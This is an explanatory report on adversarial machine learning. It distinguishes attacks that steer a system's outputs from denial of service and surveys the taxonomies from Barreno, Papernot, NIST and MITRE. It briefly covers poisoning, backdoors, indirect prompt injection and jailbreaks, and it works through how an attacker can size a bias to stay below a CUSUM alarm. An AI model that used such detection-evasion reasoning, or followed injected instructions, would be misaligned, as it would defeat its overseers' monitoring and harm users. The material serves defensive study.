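# Attacks that steer a machine-learning system's outputs, and how they differ from denial of service

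## Models, attackers and security goals

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates attacks on learned spam filters to 2004 and the first known corruption of a system's training data to 2006. The field now also covers image recognition, fraud screening and chatbots. A denial-of-service attack stops legitimate users from getting timely, usable outputs, whereas a steering attack keeps the system running but makes it produce the outputs that the attacker wants.

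### A payment screen and two attackers

To illustrate the difference, suppose a company runs every payment through a screen, a program that either lets the payment pass or holds it for review. The screen handles 100,000 payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. It catches 900 of the fraudulent payments and wrongly holds 990 of the 99,000 honest ones, so 98,910 of its decisions are correct, an accuracy of 98.91%. The 1% fraud rate is unrealistically high and was chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) put payment fraud in the European Economic Area at around 0.002% of the total value of transactions in 2024, although that figure isn't directly comparable because it measures money and the example counts payments.

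Attacker A floods the screen with requests until screening stops for two hours, which everyone notices within minutes. If payments arrive at an even rate, about 8,300 come in unchecked during those two hours.

Attacker B makes the screen pass 20 chosen fraudulent payments a day. The screen would have missed two of them anyway, so B's gain is 18. Nothing else changes. Suppose the company later learns which payments were fraudulent and puts the daily results on a dashboard:

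| | Ordinary day | Day under attacker B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments caught | 900 | 882 |
| Fraudulent payments passed | 100 | 118 |
| Honest payments wrongly held | 990 | 990 |
| Honest payments passed | 98,010 | 98,010 |
| Recall (share of fraud caught) | 90.0% | 88.2% |
| Accuracy (share of all decisions that are correct) | 98.91% | 98.89% |

Payments clear at their usual speed throughout.

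### How a model learns, and how it errs

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than hand-written rules. Vassilev and colleagues divide its life into a training stage, when it is built from data, and a deployment stage, when it is applied to new cases. The payment screen is a classifier, a model that sorts each case into one of a fixed set of classes. Its training data are past payments, each labelled fraudulent or honest.

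Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, describe a common form of training as a search through a set of candidate functions for the function *f* that minimises

> Σ ℓ(*y*, *f*(*x*)) + λρ(*f*)

Here *x* is a payment, *y* is its true label and *f*(*x*) is the model's output. The loss ℓ penalises each wrong output, and the sum runs over all the training examples. ρ penalises complexity, which discourages a function that merely memorises the quirks of its training examples, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

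An attacker who can add examples to the sum has some influence over which function is chosen. The formula minimises errors on past payments, and the company hopes that future payments will resemble them. Barreno and colleagues call this the stationarity assumption, meaning that training data and later data come from the same distribution. Ordinary changes often break this assumption, and an attacker with some control over either set of data can break it on purpose. Many companies also retrain their models on recent data to keep up with change, which can give attackers repeated opportunities to influence training.

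In security work the "positive" class is the harmful one, so a false positive is an honest payment that the screen holds, and a false negative is a fraudulent payment that it passes. On an ordinary day the example has 990 false positives and 100 false negatives. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines accuracy as the number of correct predictions divided by the total number of predictions, so accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error. Recall is the share of fraudulent payments that the screen catches, here 900 out of 1,000.

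Accuracy is misleading when the harmful class is rare. Saylor Academy's *Accuracy, Recall, Precision, and Related Metrics* illustrates this with a disease present in 0.1% of samples, where a model that always answers "no disease" is 99.9% accurate but useless. Similarly, if the payment screen passed every payment, its accuracy would be 99.00% and its recall would be zero. Its actual accuracy is slightly lower, at 98.91%, even though it catches 900 frauds.

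A third measure, precision, is the share of held payments that are fraudulent. For the screen it is 900 out of 1,890, or about 48%, so slightly more than half of the held payments that staff review are legitimate. Google's *Classification*, a page of its introductory course, explains that the choice of measure depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how rare the harmful class is. Many classifiers give each case a score, and the operator sets the threshold score at which the system acts. All of these measures depend on that threshold. Lowering it on the payment screen would catch more fraud but also hold more honest customers' payments, so recall can change by a percentage point or two because someone adjusted a setting.

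Language models produce text. During pre-training, such a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, much of which developers scrape from the public internet. Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller and better data, including example answers that people have written and comparisons in which people pick the best of several outputs. Vassilev and colleagues point out that different organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the final application. In that case, no single organisation sees everything that went into the system.

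A language model receives its input as a single sequence of text. This may contain the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), then the user's request, then documents or web pages that the surrounding software has fetched. The model has no separate channels for instructions and data, so a sentence in a fetched web page can work as a command. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separation. The consequences grow when the model runs inside an agent, a program that prompts the model repeatedly, carries out the actions it selects (such as searching the web or running code) and feeds the results back in.

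Errors are also harder to count here. Barreno and colleagues restricted their analysis to two classes because they found no straightforward way to extend it to more. A chatbot that summarises a report has no fixed list of possible answers, and no single figure measures its errors the way recall does for the payment screen.

### Security goals and threat models

Computer security has three standard goals, and NIST takes its definitions of them from US law. Confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on who may see information, so *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* treats any unauthorised disclosure as a loss of confidentiality. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction of information. Availability means timely and reliable access to and use of information.

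Researchers in adversarial machine learning usually say "privacy" where other security specialists say "confidentiality". Vassilev and colleagues explain that the term covers leaks of both a model's own details and its training data. Attackers often use such leaks for another purpose, since knowing a model's internal workings can help them plan a stronger attack on its outputs.

In the example, A attacks availability and B attacks integrity, though the legal definition of integrity fits B rather badly. B can get the screen to pass the wrong payments without changing its code or any record in the payment database. For machine learning, then, integrity has to cover what a model outputs as well as what a computer stores. Researchers draw the border between integrity and availability in different places.

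Availability carries over more easily if the whole definition is applied. The definition requires timely access, so a system that screens payments and gives perfect verdicts an hour after the money has left does not meet it. One of the alternative wordings in NIST's *availability* entry also requires that a system be usable on demand, and a server can respond to every request without meeting that requirement.

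A threat model is a description of who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what they know. Barreno and colleagues describe it as a profile of attackers' motivation and capabilities. They make motivation precise by assigning the attacker and the defender a cost or benefit for every verdict on every item. B benefits when the screen passes a fraudulent payment. Another attacker might benefit from the opposite error. Barreno and colleagues give the example of an unscrupulous merchant who wants a security filter to block a competitor's customers.

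Attackers differ in what they can do. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish an attacker who can only send queries and read the answers from one who can alter a deployed model's inputs, add to its training data, or change its parameters or source code. For language models, they add control over outside resources, such as a web page that the model will later read. Each capability has practical limits. For example, an attacker may be able to add training examples but not choose their labels, because the company's staff label everything by hand. The share of the data an attacker controls also varies, and might be 1% or 30%.

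A white-box attacker knows the system fully, including its training data and design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what queries reveal, and a gray-box attacker falls somewhere in between. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical and white-box analysis mainly as a test against the worst case. Barreno and colleagues prefer to err towards overestimating the attacker, which they describe as common practice in security research. This is sensible when testing a defence, but it is a poor guide to how often an attack happens, because few real attackers have the access assumed in the worst case.

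Attacker A only needs a way to send requests in bulk, and doesn't need to know how the screen works. Attacker B has to influence 20 particular verdicts, which requires some control over the inputs, the training data or the model itself, and usually some knowledge of how the screen will respond.

### Four methods of attack

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model produces a wrong output, without changing the model itself. For example, a fraudster might disguise a payment so that a fraud detector classifies it as legitimate. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. In image recognition, the change is often too small for a person to see.

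In data poisoning, the attacker adds or changes training data so that the trained model misbehaves, either on a few chosen cases (targeted poisoning) or on all or most inputs (availability poisoning).

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger might be a small square of white pixels in an image or a particular phrase in a text. Attackers often plant backdoors by poisoning the training data, then activate them by presenting the trigger in an input. Vassilev and colleagues know of no other kind of attack in the literature on predictive models, such as classifiers, that requires control of both the training data and the later inputs.

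Indirect prompt injection is specific to language models. Someone other than the user hides instructions in content that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model may follow them. The user is often the victim, and may only have asked for a summary.

These names describe methods, and the same method can serve different goals. Vassilev and colleagues list data poisoning and indirect prompt injection under both availability and integrity. For example, an injected instruction can stop a chatbot from using its search tool or make it recommend a fraudulent product. An investigator who finds poisoned records in the payment company's training data still has to work out what the attacker wanted.

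The consequences of an attack also depend on whether anyone notices it. Barreno and colleagues wrote in 2010 that users who detect a failure may lose confidence in the system and abandon it, and that if they do not detect it, "the risks can be even greater". This is a remark in their introduction, unsupported by measurements, but the payment screen shows how it could happen. After attacker A, the company knows which two hours of payments to review. Under attacker B, it keeps trusting the screen, and 18 more fraudulent payments clear every day.

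## How integrity and availability attacks are defined

Early definitions of integrity and availability attacks on machine learning were based on the kind of error an attack causes. Later definitions are mostly based on what the attacker wants. Both approaches give the same label to the attack by attacker B, who gets chosen frauds past the payment screen, but different labels to many other attacks.

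### Sorting attacks by the errors they cause

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, took an intrusion detector as their running example. This is a program that watches network traffic and classifies each event as normal or as an intrusion. They described attacks on such a system along three axes:

- Influence: a causative attack alters the training process through the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and uses other means, such as probing the detector to learn how it responds.
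- Specificity: a targeted attack concerns one particular case or a small set of cases. In an indiscriminate attack the attacker has a more flexible aim, such as getting any intrusion at all past the detector.
- Security violation: an integrity attack makes the detector classify intrusions as normal, which produces false negatives. An availability attack causes so many errors, both false negatives and false positives, that the system becomes "effectively unusable".

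They called availability the broader class. One outcome they had in mind was an administrator who has to switch the detector off.

Barreno and colleagues kept the three axes in their 2010 paper but changed the distinction between integrity and availability attacks. They based it on two goals, keeping attackers away from a system's assets and keeping them from interfering with its normal operation. They defined integrity attacks as those that "compromise assets via false negatives" and availability attacks as those that "cause denial of service, usually via false positives". Suppose someone corrupts the payment screen so badly that it misses half of the fraud and holds half of the honest payments. This is a single availability attack under the 2006 definition, but under the 2010 definition the missed fraud violates integrity and the held payments violate availability.

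The 2010 version also defines the attacks mathematically. Let *C*(*x*, *y*, *f*(*x*)) be the defender's cost when the system gives the verdict *f*(*x*) on a case *x* with true label *y*, where 1 means harmful and 0 means harmless. An integrity attack concentrates high costs where *y* = 1 and *f*(*x*) = 0, and an availability attack where *y* = 0 and *f*(*x*) = 1. Specificity determines how many cases carry the high cost.

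Because the axes are independent, they give at least eight classes of attack, which Barreno and colleagues illustrated with an email filter. In a causative integrity attack, a spammer might send harmless messages containing the words of a future spam campaign, so that the filter retrains on them and later lets the campaign through. In a causative availability attack, the attacker mixes ordinary words into obvious spam, and the retrained filter starts blocking ordinary email. An exploratory integrity attack disguises a spam message to get it past an unchanged filter. Their example of an exploratory availability attack is a flood of messages into someone's inbox. A flood can do its damage without causing any false positives, so the definition needs the word "usually".

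Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in a paper that shares the title *Adversarial Machine Learning* with NIST's taxonomy, added privacy violations to the security axis, meaning attacks that use a system's responses to infer confidential information. They defined availability attacks in both of the earlier ways. Their list of categories uses the 2006 wording, which includes both false positives and false negatives, but the explanation that follows describes benign cases "incorrectly filtered as false positives". Three of them had also worked on the earlier papers, so even this small group hadn't settled on one boundary between integrity and availability attacks.

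Huang and colleagues describe an experiment on a detector that looks for denial-of-service attacks in internet backbone traffic. They showed that an attacker could add extra traffic to corrupt the detector's training data, causing it to miss a later flood. They classified this as an integrity attack because it raised the detector's false-negative rate, although the attacker's eventual aim was to deny service on the network. Since such an attack affects both the detector's integrity and the network's availability, an analyst has to say which system a label refers to.

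### Systems without a harmful class

Definitions based on false negatives and false positives suit a spam filter because, like any guard, it only decides what to let in and what to keep out. A false negative may let an attacker reach whatever the guard protects, which compromises integrity, and a false positive denies a legitimate user a service, which compromises availability.

Many machine-learning systems don't guard anything. If a seller manipulates an online shop's recommender, a model that ranks products for each customer, so that a poor kettle rises from fortieth place to second, the 38 products it passes each drop one place. One could describe this as wrongly accepting the kettle or as wrongly rejecting its competitors, and both descriptions fit the ranking equally well.

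A regression model outputs a number, such as the estimated value of a house. Its errors have a size and a direction, and a seller may gain from a high estimate while a buyer gains from a low one. If an analyst set a threshold and called every estimate above it positive, an overvaluation of £30,000 would count as an error only if it pushed the estimate over the threshold.

A chatbot does not even have a threshold. If it gives a false summary of a report, it has made an error, but it has neither let in something harmful nor kept out something harmless. Barreno and colleagues wrote their definitions only for two-class systems, so the difficulty comes from applying them to other kinds of systems.

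The word "positive" can be ambiguous even with two classes. In face recognition, a positive usually means a match, which grants access. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, treats attacks that induce false positives in such a system as attacks on the integrity of authentication. This fits the 2010 definition if "positive" instead means "impostor", because admitting an impostor is then a false negative. Under either meaning, the important fact is that the system admits the wrong person.

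### Sorting attacks by what the attacker wants

Papernot and colleagues defined attacks on integrity as "those that induce particular outputs or behaviors of the adversary's choosing". This definition covers the kettle, house and chatbot examples without referring to positives. An attack counts as an availability attack if the chosen behaviour is meant to prevent access to meaningful outputs or to features of the system. This makes availability attacks a special case of inducing chosen behaviour, whereas in 2006 they were the broader class.

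They describe attacks on integrity and availability as "closely related in goal and method", and their examples overlap. Under integrity, they discuss lowering a model's confidence, since an intrusion detector may raise an alarm only when its confidence passes a threshold. They also list reduced confidence among the aims of availability attacks, along with reduced consistency, lower speed and loss of access. For a self-driving car, they count a misread traffic sign that makes the car accelerate as an integrity failure and erratic driving as an availability failure, though very similar changes to the car's inputs might cause both.

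Papernot and colleagues also observed that availability is ill defined for a model on its own and makes sense only for the whole system. A trained model is a mathematical function, so it can't be offline or late the way the servers, queues and software that run it can.

In the 2025 NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues define attacks separately for predictive AI, such as the payment screen, and generative AI, such as a chatbot. For predictive AI, an availability breakdown is deliberate interference that keeps others from getting "timely and reliable access" to the system's services. An integrity violation is deliberate interference that makes a system fail at its intended task and give predictions that serve the attacker's goal.

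An attack meets the integrity definition only if the model misperforms and its errors serve the attacker. A drop in accuracy satisfies the first condition. The second excludes very little if the attacker's objective may be "as many errors as possible", because every successful attack on accuracy then achieves it. It becomes useful only when the objective concerns the content of the outputs, such as a verdict of "honest" on a particular fraudulent payment.

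Vassilev and colleagues often classify poisoning by its breadth, putting damage to the whole model under availability and changes to a few chosen cases under integrity. This leads them to disagree with other researchers about some attacks, such as one on Polygraph, a tool that learned to recognise computer worms (programs that spread from machine to machine) by the patterns in their network traffic. Perdisci and colleagues fed Polygraph misleading traffic so that the patterns it learned no longer identified the worm. Papernot and colleagues discuss this attack under integrity, but Vassilev and colleagues place it under availability because it degrades the entire model and so effectively prevents its use. The 2010 definition would also point to integrity, since a worm that the tool fails to recognise is a false negative.

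A similar disagreement concerns detectors that watch industrial machinery for attacks. Operators often retrain these detectors on recent data. During training, an attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors so that the detector later misses a real attack. Vassilev and colleagues list this under availability poisoning, but it follows the same plan as the backbone-detector attack that Huang and colleagues called an integrity attack. It also seems to meet NIST's own definition of an integrity violation, because the detector misperforms and its output, "no attack", is what the attacker needs.

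For generative AI, availability means timely and consistent access to a system's "outputs or functionality". Because "functionality" includes parts of a system, a hidden instruction that stops a chatbot from using its search tool breaks availability even if the chatbot still responds to every message. The definition of an integrity violation is almost the same as for predictive AI, with "output" in place of "predictions".

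Vassilev and colleagues add a category for generative AI called misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets around the system owner's restrictions. A common example is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a chatbot to produce content its developer meant it to refuse. Taken literally, the definition of an integrity violation covers jailbreaks too, since the chatbot fails at its intended task and the attacker gets the desired output. The categories are still worth separating because the attacker is usually the one who receives a jailbreak's output, whereas the integrity violations that Vassilev and colleagues emphasise exploit the trust of somebody else who relies on the system.

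### Classifications in use in 2026

*ATLAS* (2020) is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, still updates. It groups attackers' methods, called techniques, by their immediate aims, called tactics. Release 2026.07 puts integrity and availability attacks under a single tactic, Impact, in which the attacker tries to "manipulate, interrupt, erode confidence in, or destroy" AI systems and data. ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on computer systems in general, defines Impact almost identically but leaves out eroding confidence. Getting past AI-enabled security software is a separate tactic, Defense Evasion, so attacker B's disguised payments might belong there instead.

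The names of techniques in MITRE's ATLAS don't always follow NIST's usage. In *Erode AI Model Integrity*, an attacker degrades a model's performance until its owner loses confidence in it and wastes time and money on repairs and on doing the work by hand. Despite its name, this technique gradually makes a system unusable, much like an availability attack as defined in 2006. *Erode Dataset Integrity* similarly makes a dataset less useful and less trusted. *Denial of AI Service* is closer to the ordinary meaning of its name, and covers both floods of requests and inputs that require a lot of useless computation.

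In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, Wang and Luan (2026) classify attacks by whether they go from data to data, data to model, model to data, or model to model. Poisoning and jailbreaks both go from data to model, and stealing a model by querying it goes from model to model. This classification helps trace how one attack makes another easier. For instance, Wang and Luan cite work in which poisoning made it easier to infer whose data a model had trained on. The classification is less useful for separating steering from denial of service, because poisoning goes from data to model whether the attacker wants to cause one wrong classification or make the whole classifier useless. They list no denial-of-service attacks under any of the four directions.

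Other recent work keeps the traditional division but defines it loosely. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) counts incorrect, unreliable and tampered responses as integrity failures, whether or not the attacker benefits from their content. Under that definition, random errors from a sabotaged model violate integrity. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks on models that run on users' own devices, similarly associates integrity with compromised results and reduced dependability. It reserves availability for attacks that disrupt, restrict or prevent legitimate users' access to a service.

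The table below classifies four attacks under each of the main schemes. These classifications are inferences from the published definitions, because none of these works discusses the payment screen.

| Scheme | A flood of requests stops the payment screen | A fraudster disguises a payment so that it passes | Poisoned training data makes the screen hold one competitor's payments | Hidden text on a web page makes a chatbot recommend a product |
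|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues, 2006 | No clear place | Integrity | Availability | No clear place |
| Barreno and colleagues, 2010 | Availability | Integrity | Availability | No clear place |
| Huang and colleagues, 2011 | No clear place | Integrity | Availability | No clear place |
| Papernot and colleagues, 2016 | Availability | Integrity | Both | Integrity |
| Vassilev and colleagues, 2025 | Availability | Integrity | Integrity | Integrity |
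| MITRE, 2026 release | Impact | Defense Evasion | Impact | Impact |
| Wang and Luan, 2026 | No clear place | Data to data | Data to model | Data to model, if treated like a jailbreak |

Two of the older schemes define availability attacks as ones that cause classification errors. The flood has no clear place in them because a screen that has stopped classifies nothing. NIST's definition covers the flood, although Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the underlying computer platform to conventional security taxonomies.

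The definitions differ most on the competitor's payments. Under the 2010 definition, this is an availability attack because the error is that an honest payment is held. Under NIST's scheme, it is an integrity attack because the attacker has used targeted poisoning to change chosen verdicts. Under the definitions of Papernot and colleagues, it is both, because the attacker has chosen an output and that output denies someone a service.

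### Property, visibility and breadth

Which property a system loses, whether anyone notices, and how many cases the attack affects are three separate questions. People often combine them by imagining an integrity attack as an unnoticed change to a few outputs, and an availability attack as an obvious failure that affects everyone.

None of the definitions above requires an integrity attack to be stealthy. Vassilev and colleagues write that adversarial examples are "often" stealthy and that integrity attacks by indirect prompt injection "often" change a model's behaviour in subtle ways, which leaves room for exceptions. If a car misreads a sign and suddenly accelerates, for example, its passengers notice the integrity violation immediately. MITRE similarly writes in its description of Impact that business processes can look fine "in some cases".

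The backbone experiment shows that some integrity attacks are easier to notice than others. Huang and colleagues simulated four integrity attacks that differed only in whether the attacker increased the added traffic by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% each week. The faster increases made the detector miss many more attacks within a few weeks. The slower ones took many weeks to do the same damage but were harder to notice.

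Availability attacks can also go unnoticed. If a filter blocks a particular email, the recipient may never learn that anyone sent it. A user whose chatbot has lost its search tool may simply receive an answer based on older information. Barreno and colleagues warned in 2006 that gradual causative attacks may be difficult to detect, and they did not limit the warning to integrity attacks.

Whether an attack is noticed also depends on who is looking. If the screen wrongly holds a customer's honest payment, the customer may find out within minutes, but the company sees only one more held payment on top of the 1,890 it holds on an ordinary day. Anyone who describes an attack as "undetected" in an incident report should therefore state who failed to detect it.

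Breadth also varies independently. Barreno and colleagues included an availability attack that makes a system unusable for just one person or service. Conversely, a hidden instruction could make a chatbot recommend the same fraudulent product to every user who asks for advice. Vassilev and colleagues' discussion of targeted poisoning includes attacks on an entire subpopulation, meaning all cases that share certain features. MITRE's *Poison AI Model* covers both changes limited to particular categories or topics and a general loss of performance.

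The word "indiscriminate" has two meanings here. In the 2006 scheme, it describes how selective the attacker is. An indiscriminate integrity attacker is satisfied with getting any one intrusion past the detector, so a single error may be enough. The 2010 paper also uses the word to describe how much damage an attack does, when the attack makes a classifier fail on a broad class of cases.

How many payments an attack affects is a poor test of whether it is an integrity attack. Suppose attacker B made the payment screen pass all 1,000 frauds a day instead of a chosen 20. Recall would fall to zero, while honest payments would clear as usual. The larger attack would do more damage and probably be easier to notice, but B would still be seeking the same kind of output from a working screen, so it would still be an integrity attack rather than an availability attack.

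The popular pictures reflect real tendencies. Attacks that degrade a whole model usually show up in standard performance measures, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, and attackers who steer a system usually have good reasons to avoid detection. These are claims about how attackers behave and what defenders measure, so evidence could show them to be wrong in a particular case. Defining integrity attacks as stealthy would make the second claim true by definition and leave conspicuous steering attacks without a name.

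### Working definitions

An integrity attack is usually a steering attack, which makes a running system produce outputs the attacker wants. An availability attack is usually a denial of service, which stops legitimate users from getting timely, usable outputs. The rest of this report uses "steering attack" and "denial of service" in these senses, and uses "integrity violation" and "availability breakdown" as the 2025 NIST taxonomy defines them.

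The outputs the attacker "wants" must have particular content, such as an approved payment or a recommended product. Someone who corrupts a classifier only to make it worthless is denying service, even if it still responds to every request in milliseconds, because its outputs are no longer usable. Neither definition includes a condition about secrecy or the number of cases.

A single attack can meet both definitions. The merchant who gets the screen to hold a competitor's payments steers the screen and denies service to the competitor. In other cases the label depends on the attacker's motive, which investigators may not know. The attack on Polygraph was steering if the attacker wanted a particular worm to spread unnoticed, and denial of service if the attacker wanted operators to abandon the tool. Investigators who can't determine the motive can leave it open and still record what the system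 got wrong, who noticed and how many cases were affected.

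## Why steering favours small, lasting changes

Researchers tend to expect steering attacks to be subtle, mainly because of the attacker's incentives, though such attacks don't have to be. An attacker who profits from a system's outputs loses that profit once somebody stops or corrects the system, and a large change makes this more likely. This argument doesn't apply to every attacker, and where it does apply, it doesn't determine how small the change should be.

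### The incentive argument

The argument has four premises:

1. A steering attacker gains when people or other programs act on the system's outputs.
2. They act on the outputs only while they trust the system.
3. The gain stops when the operator detects the attack.
4. Operators detect large changes sooner than small ones.

Attacker B, who gets 20 chosen frauds a day past the payment screen, fits all four. B earns money only because the company releases the payments that the screen passes. If the company learned that someone had compromised the screen, it would check payments some other way. Getting all 1,000 frauds a day past the screen would earn B far more at first, but the company would probably investigate as soon as it learned which payments were fraudulent.

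B therefore has to weigh the size of the change against how long it lasts. Let *g*(*s*) be B's gain per day from a change of size *s*, and let *T*(*s*) be the average number of days before the company detects it. B's expected total is roughly *g*(*s*) × *T*(*s*). Halving the number of payments halves *g*, so it benefits B only if *T* more than doubles. The fourth premise is only that *T* increases, which is a weaker condition.

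A denial-of-service attacker gains from the disruption itself. Attacker A wants screening to stop, and an extortionist who demands money to end an outage needs the victim to notice it. Detection still hurts A, because the company can then block the flood, but the company can't undo the earlier disruption. A also gains little from a very small effect. If every verdict arrived a millisecond late for a year, perhaps no customer would be worse off.

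The cost model of Barreno and colleagues doesn't capture this difference. To simplify the explanation, they assume that each cost to the defender brings the attacker a similar benefit, so a more damaging set of errors is always better for the attacker. In the incentive argument, the attacker also has future income to lose by doing too much damage now.

### Attackers who don't fit the argument

An attacker who needs only one output has little reason to care about the third premise. Suppose B wants the screen to pass a single payment of £5 million. Once nobody can recall the money, B loses nothing if the company discovers the manipulation the next morning. B may still want to leave other payments alone, since strange verdicts could alert staff before the large payment arrives. The attack is then narrow but brief, and B has no need to limit how wrong the screen's verdict on that one payment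 is.

The first two premises do not hold for attackers who want publicity, because these attackers want people to see a bad output and do not need anyone to believe it or act on it. For example, the users who got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post offensive messages in 2016 had nothing to gain from a change too small to notice.

The second premise can also fail because of how an organisation works, so that the attacker keeps earning after detection. Software may go on releasing payments for hours after staff begin to doubt the screen. The company may even keep a screen it knows is compromised, because without one it would let through all 1,000 frauds a day.

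Some attackers who want to deny service also need patience. A competitor who wants the company to give up on its fraud screen could make it slightly worse every week. A sudden collapse would probably lead to an investigation and a return to last month's model, whereas staff might blame a slow decline on changing fraud patterns. Saboteurs of physical equipment can have similar reasons to hide. Stuxnet, a worm that reprogrammed industrial controllers and concealed the changes, was discovered in June 2010 but had probably been released more than a year earlier, according to Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues in *Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (2011).

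An attacker's incentive to stay hidden comes from needing the system to keep running under their influence for some time. Most steering attackers need this and most denial-of-service attackers don't, but an investigator can't infer an attacker's goal from stealth.

### How much bias an alarm permits

Whether a smaller change earns the attacker more depends on how quickly the defender's alarm responds to changes of different sizes. The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test, a standard method for detecting small, persistent changes, adds up deviations and raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold.

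Suppose a monitor records one number *z* per period, such as the number of frauds that got through in a day, rescaled so that it normally has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An attack raises the mean by *d*, so *d* measures the attacker's bias in units of ordinary noise. A CUSUM tuned to this shift updates its sum *S* as follows:

> new *S* = max(0, old *S* + *dz* − *d*²/2)

The alarm goes off when *S* reaches *h*. The quantity *dz* − *d*²/2 is the logarithm of the ratio of *z*'s probability under attack to its probability in normal operation. It averages −*d*²/2 in normal operation, which keeps *S* near zero, and +*d*²/2 under attack, which makes *S* climb.

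The diffusion approximation replaces this jumping sum with a continuous random path that has the same average drift and the same variance, *d*² per period, and that can't go below zero. Let *u*(*s*) be the average time the path takes to reach *h* from a starting point *s*. Under attack, *u* satisfies (*d*²/2)*u*′ + (*d*²/2)*u*″ = −1, with *u*′(0) = 0 and *u*(*h*) = 0. Solving this for a path that starts at zero gives the mean delay before the alarm. Solving it again with the drift reversed gives the mean time between false alarms:

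> mean time between false alarms = 2(e^*h* − *h* − 1)/*d*²
>
> mean delay under attack = 2(e^−*h* + *h* − 1)/*d*²

Multiplying the delay by *d* gives the total bias that the attacker accumulates before the alarm. The table shows the results when the defender accepts an average of one false alarm every 10,000 periods. The figures were calculated for this report. For each *d*, the first formula gives *h*, and the second then gives the delay.

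| Shift *d*, in noise standard deviations | Threshold *h* | Mean delay, in periods | Total bias before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.52 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 7.14 | 49 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 4.01 | 605 | 61 |
| 0.03 | 2.02 | 2,560 | 77 |
| 0.01 | 0.86 | 5,640 | 56 |

Smaller shifts do better at first because evidence shrinks faster than harm. Halving *d* halves the harm per period but cuts the average evidence per period, *d*²/2, to a quarter. The delay before detection therefore more than doubles, as the incentive argument requires.

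Shrinking the shift eventually stops helping the attacker, because the alarm also goes off by chance, on average once every 10,000 periods. As *d* approaches zero, the mean delay approaches that limit, so the total bias approaches zero. A shift of 0.001 lasts about 9,400 periods and accumulates a bias of 9.4.

The best shift lies between these extremes. If *A* is the mean time between false alarms, the two formulas combine to give

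> total bias = √(2*A*) × (e^−*h* + *h* − 1)/√(e^*h* − *h* − 1)

The part that depends on *h* peaks at about 0.543, when *h* is about 2.15. The maximum total bias is therefore about 0.77√*A*. For *A* = 10,000, the maximum is 77, and the attacker reaches it with a shift of about 0.033 that lasts about 2,330 periods on average. Making false alarms four times rarer doubles the maximum to 154.

On the payment screen, suppose each of the 1,000 daily frauds independently has a 10% chance of getting through. The daily number that get through then has a standard deviation of about 9.5, so B's 18 extra payments a day are a shift of 1.9 standard deviations. If the company accepts one false alarm a year, an alarm tuned to that shift goes off after about three days, by which time B has gained about 55 payments. B would gain the most at a steady rate of about 1.6 extra payments a day, which would go undetected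 for about 85 days and bring the total to 139.

This advantage depends heavily on the third premise. If B can start again soon after each detection, the faster attack earns more over a year. At these two rates, the attacks break even when about 50 days pass between detection and the next attack. Patience makes sense for an attacker who needs several months to regain access, but much less for one who can return within a week.

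The derivation also assumes that the noise is normally distributed and independent from one period to the next, with a known mean and variance. It treats the attack as a constant shift that begins when the sum is at zero, and the harm as proportional to the total bias. The approximation is rough for large shifts, where the alarm goes off after only a few periods.

Tuning the alarm to the attacker's exact shift favours the defender, but the defender usually won't know that shift. Suppose the defender tunes the alarm to a shift of 1 and the attacker knows this. With one false alarm every 10,000 periods, the attacker does best with a shift of about 0.08 and accumulates a bias of about 289, nearly four times the maximum against a perfectly tuned alarm. Running several CUSUMs tuned to different shifts would reduce this advantage but produce more false alarms unless the defender raised the thresholds.

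The evidence per period, *d*²/2, is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. Here it is the average logarithm of the probability ratio when the attack is under way. An analyst can use it to measure stealth without choosing a detector. If the divergence is zero, the monitored numbers have the same distribution with and without the attack, and no test on them can do better than chance. If it is small, every test that keeps false alarms rare needs many observations to detect the attack. The measure applies only to the numbers the defender records, so an attack that is invisible in a daily total might be obvious in one merchant's records.

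### Hidden attacks on power grids and industrial plants

Control engineers studied this problem in physical systems, where a model predicts each sensor's reading. The residual is the difference between the predicted and actual readings, and a large one suggests a fault or an attack.

Power grid operators can't measure everything directly, so they estimate the grid's state from many meters. Liu, Ning and Reiter's *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2011; preliminary version 2009) examines the linear model *z* = *Hx* + *e*, where *x* is the unknown state, *z* is the list of meter readings, *e* is measurement error, and the matrix *H* describes the grid's layout. The control centre calculates an estimate *x̂* and treats the readings as bad if the length of the residual *z* − *Hx̂* exceeds a threshold.

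If an attacker adds *a* = *Hc* to the readings, for some list of errors *c*, the estimate moves by exactly *c*. The actual and predicted readings both move by *Hc*, so the residual stays the same. In a simpler case, two meters measure the same flow, and an attacker who raises both readings by 5 units avoids the disagreement that raising only one would cause. In simulations on a test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that an attacker usually needed to compromise only 10 to put a chosen error into one state variable.

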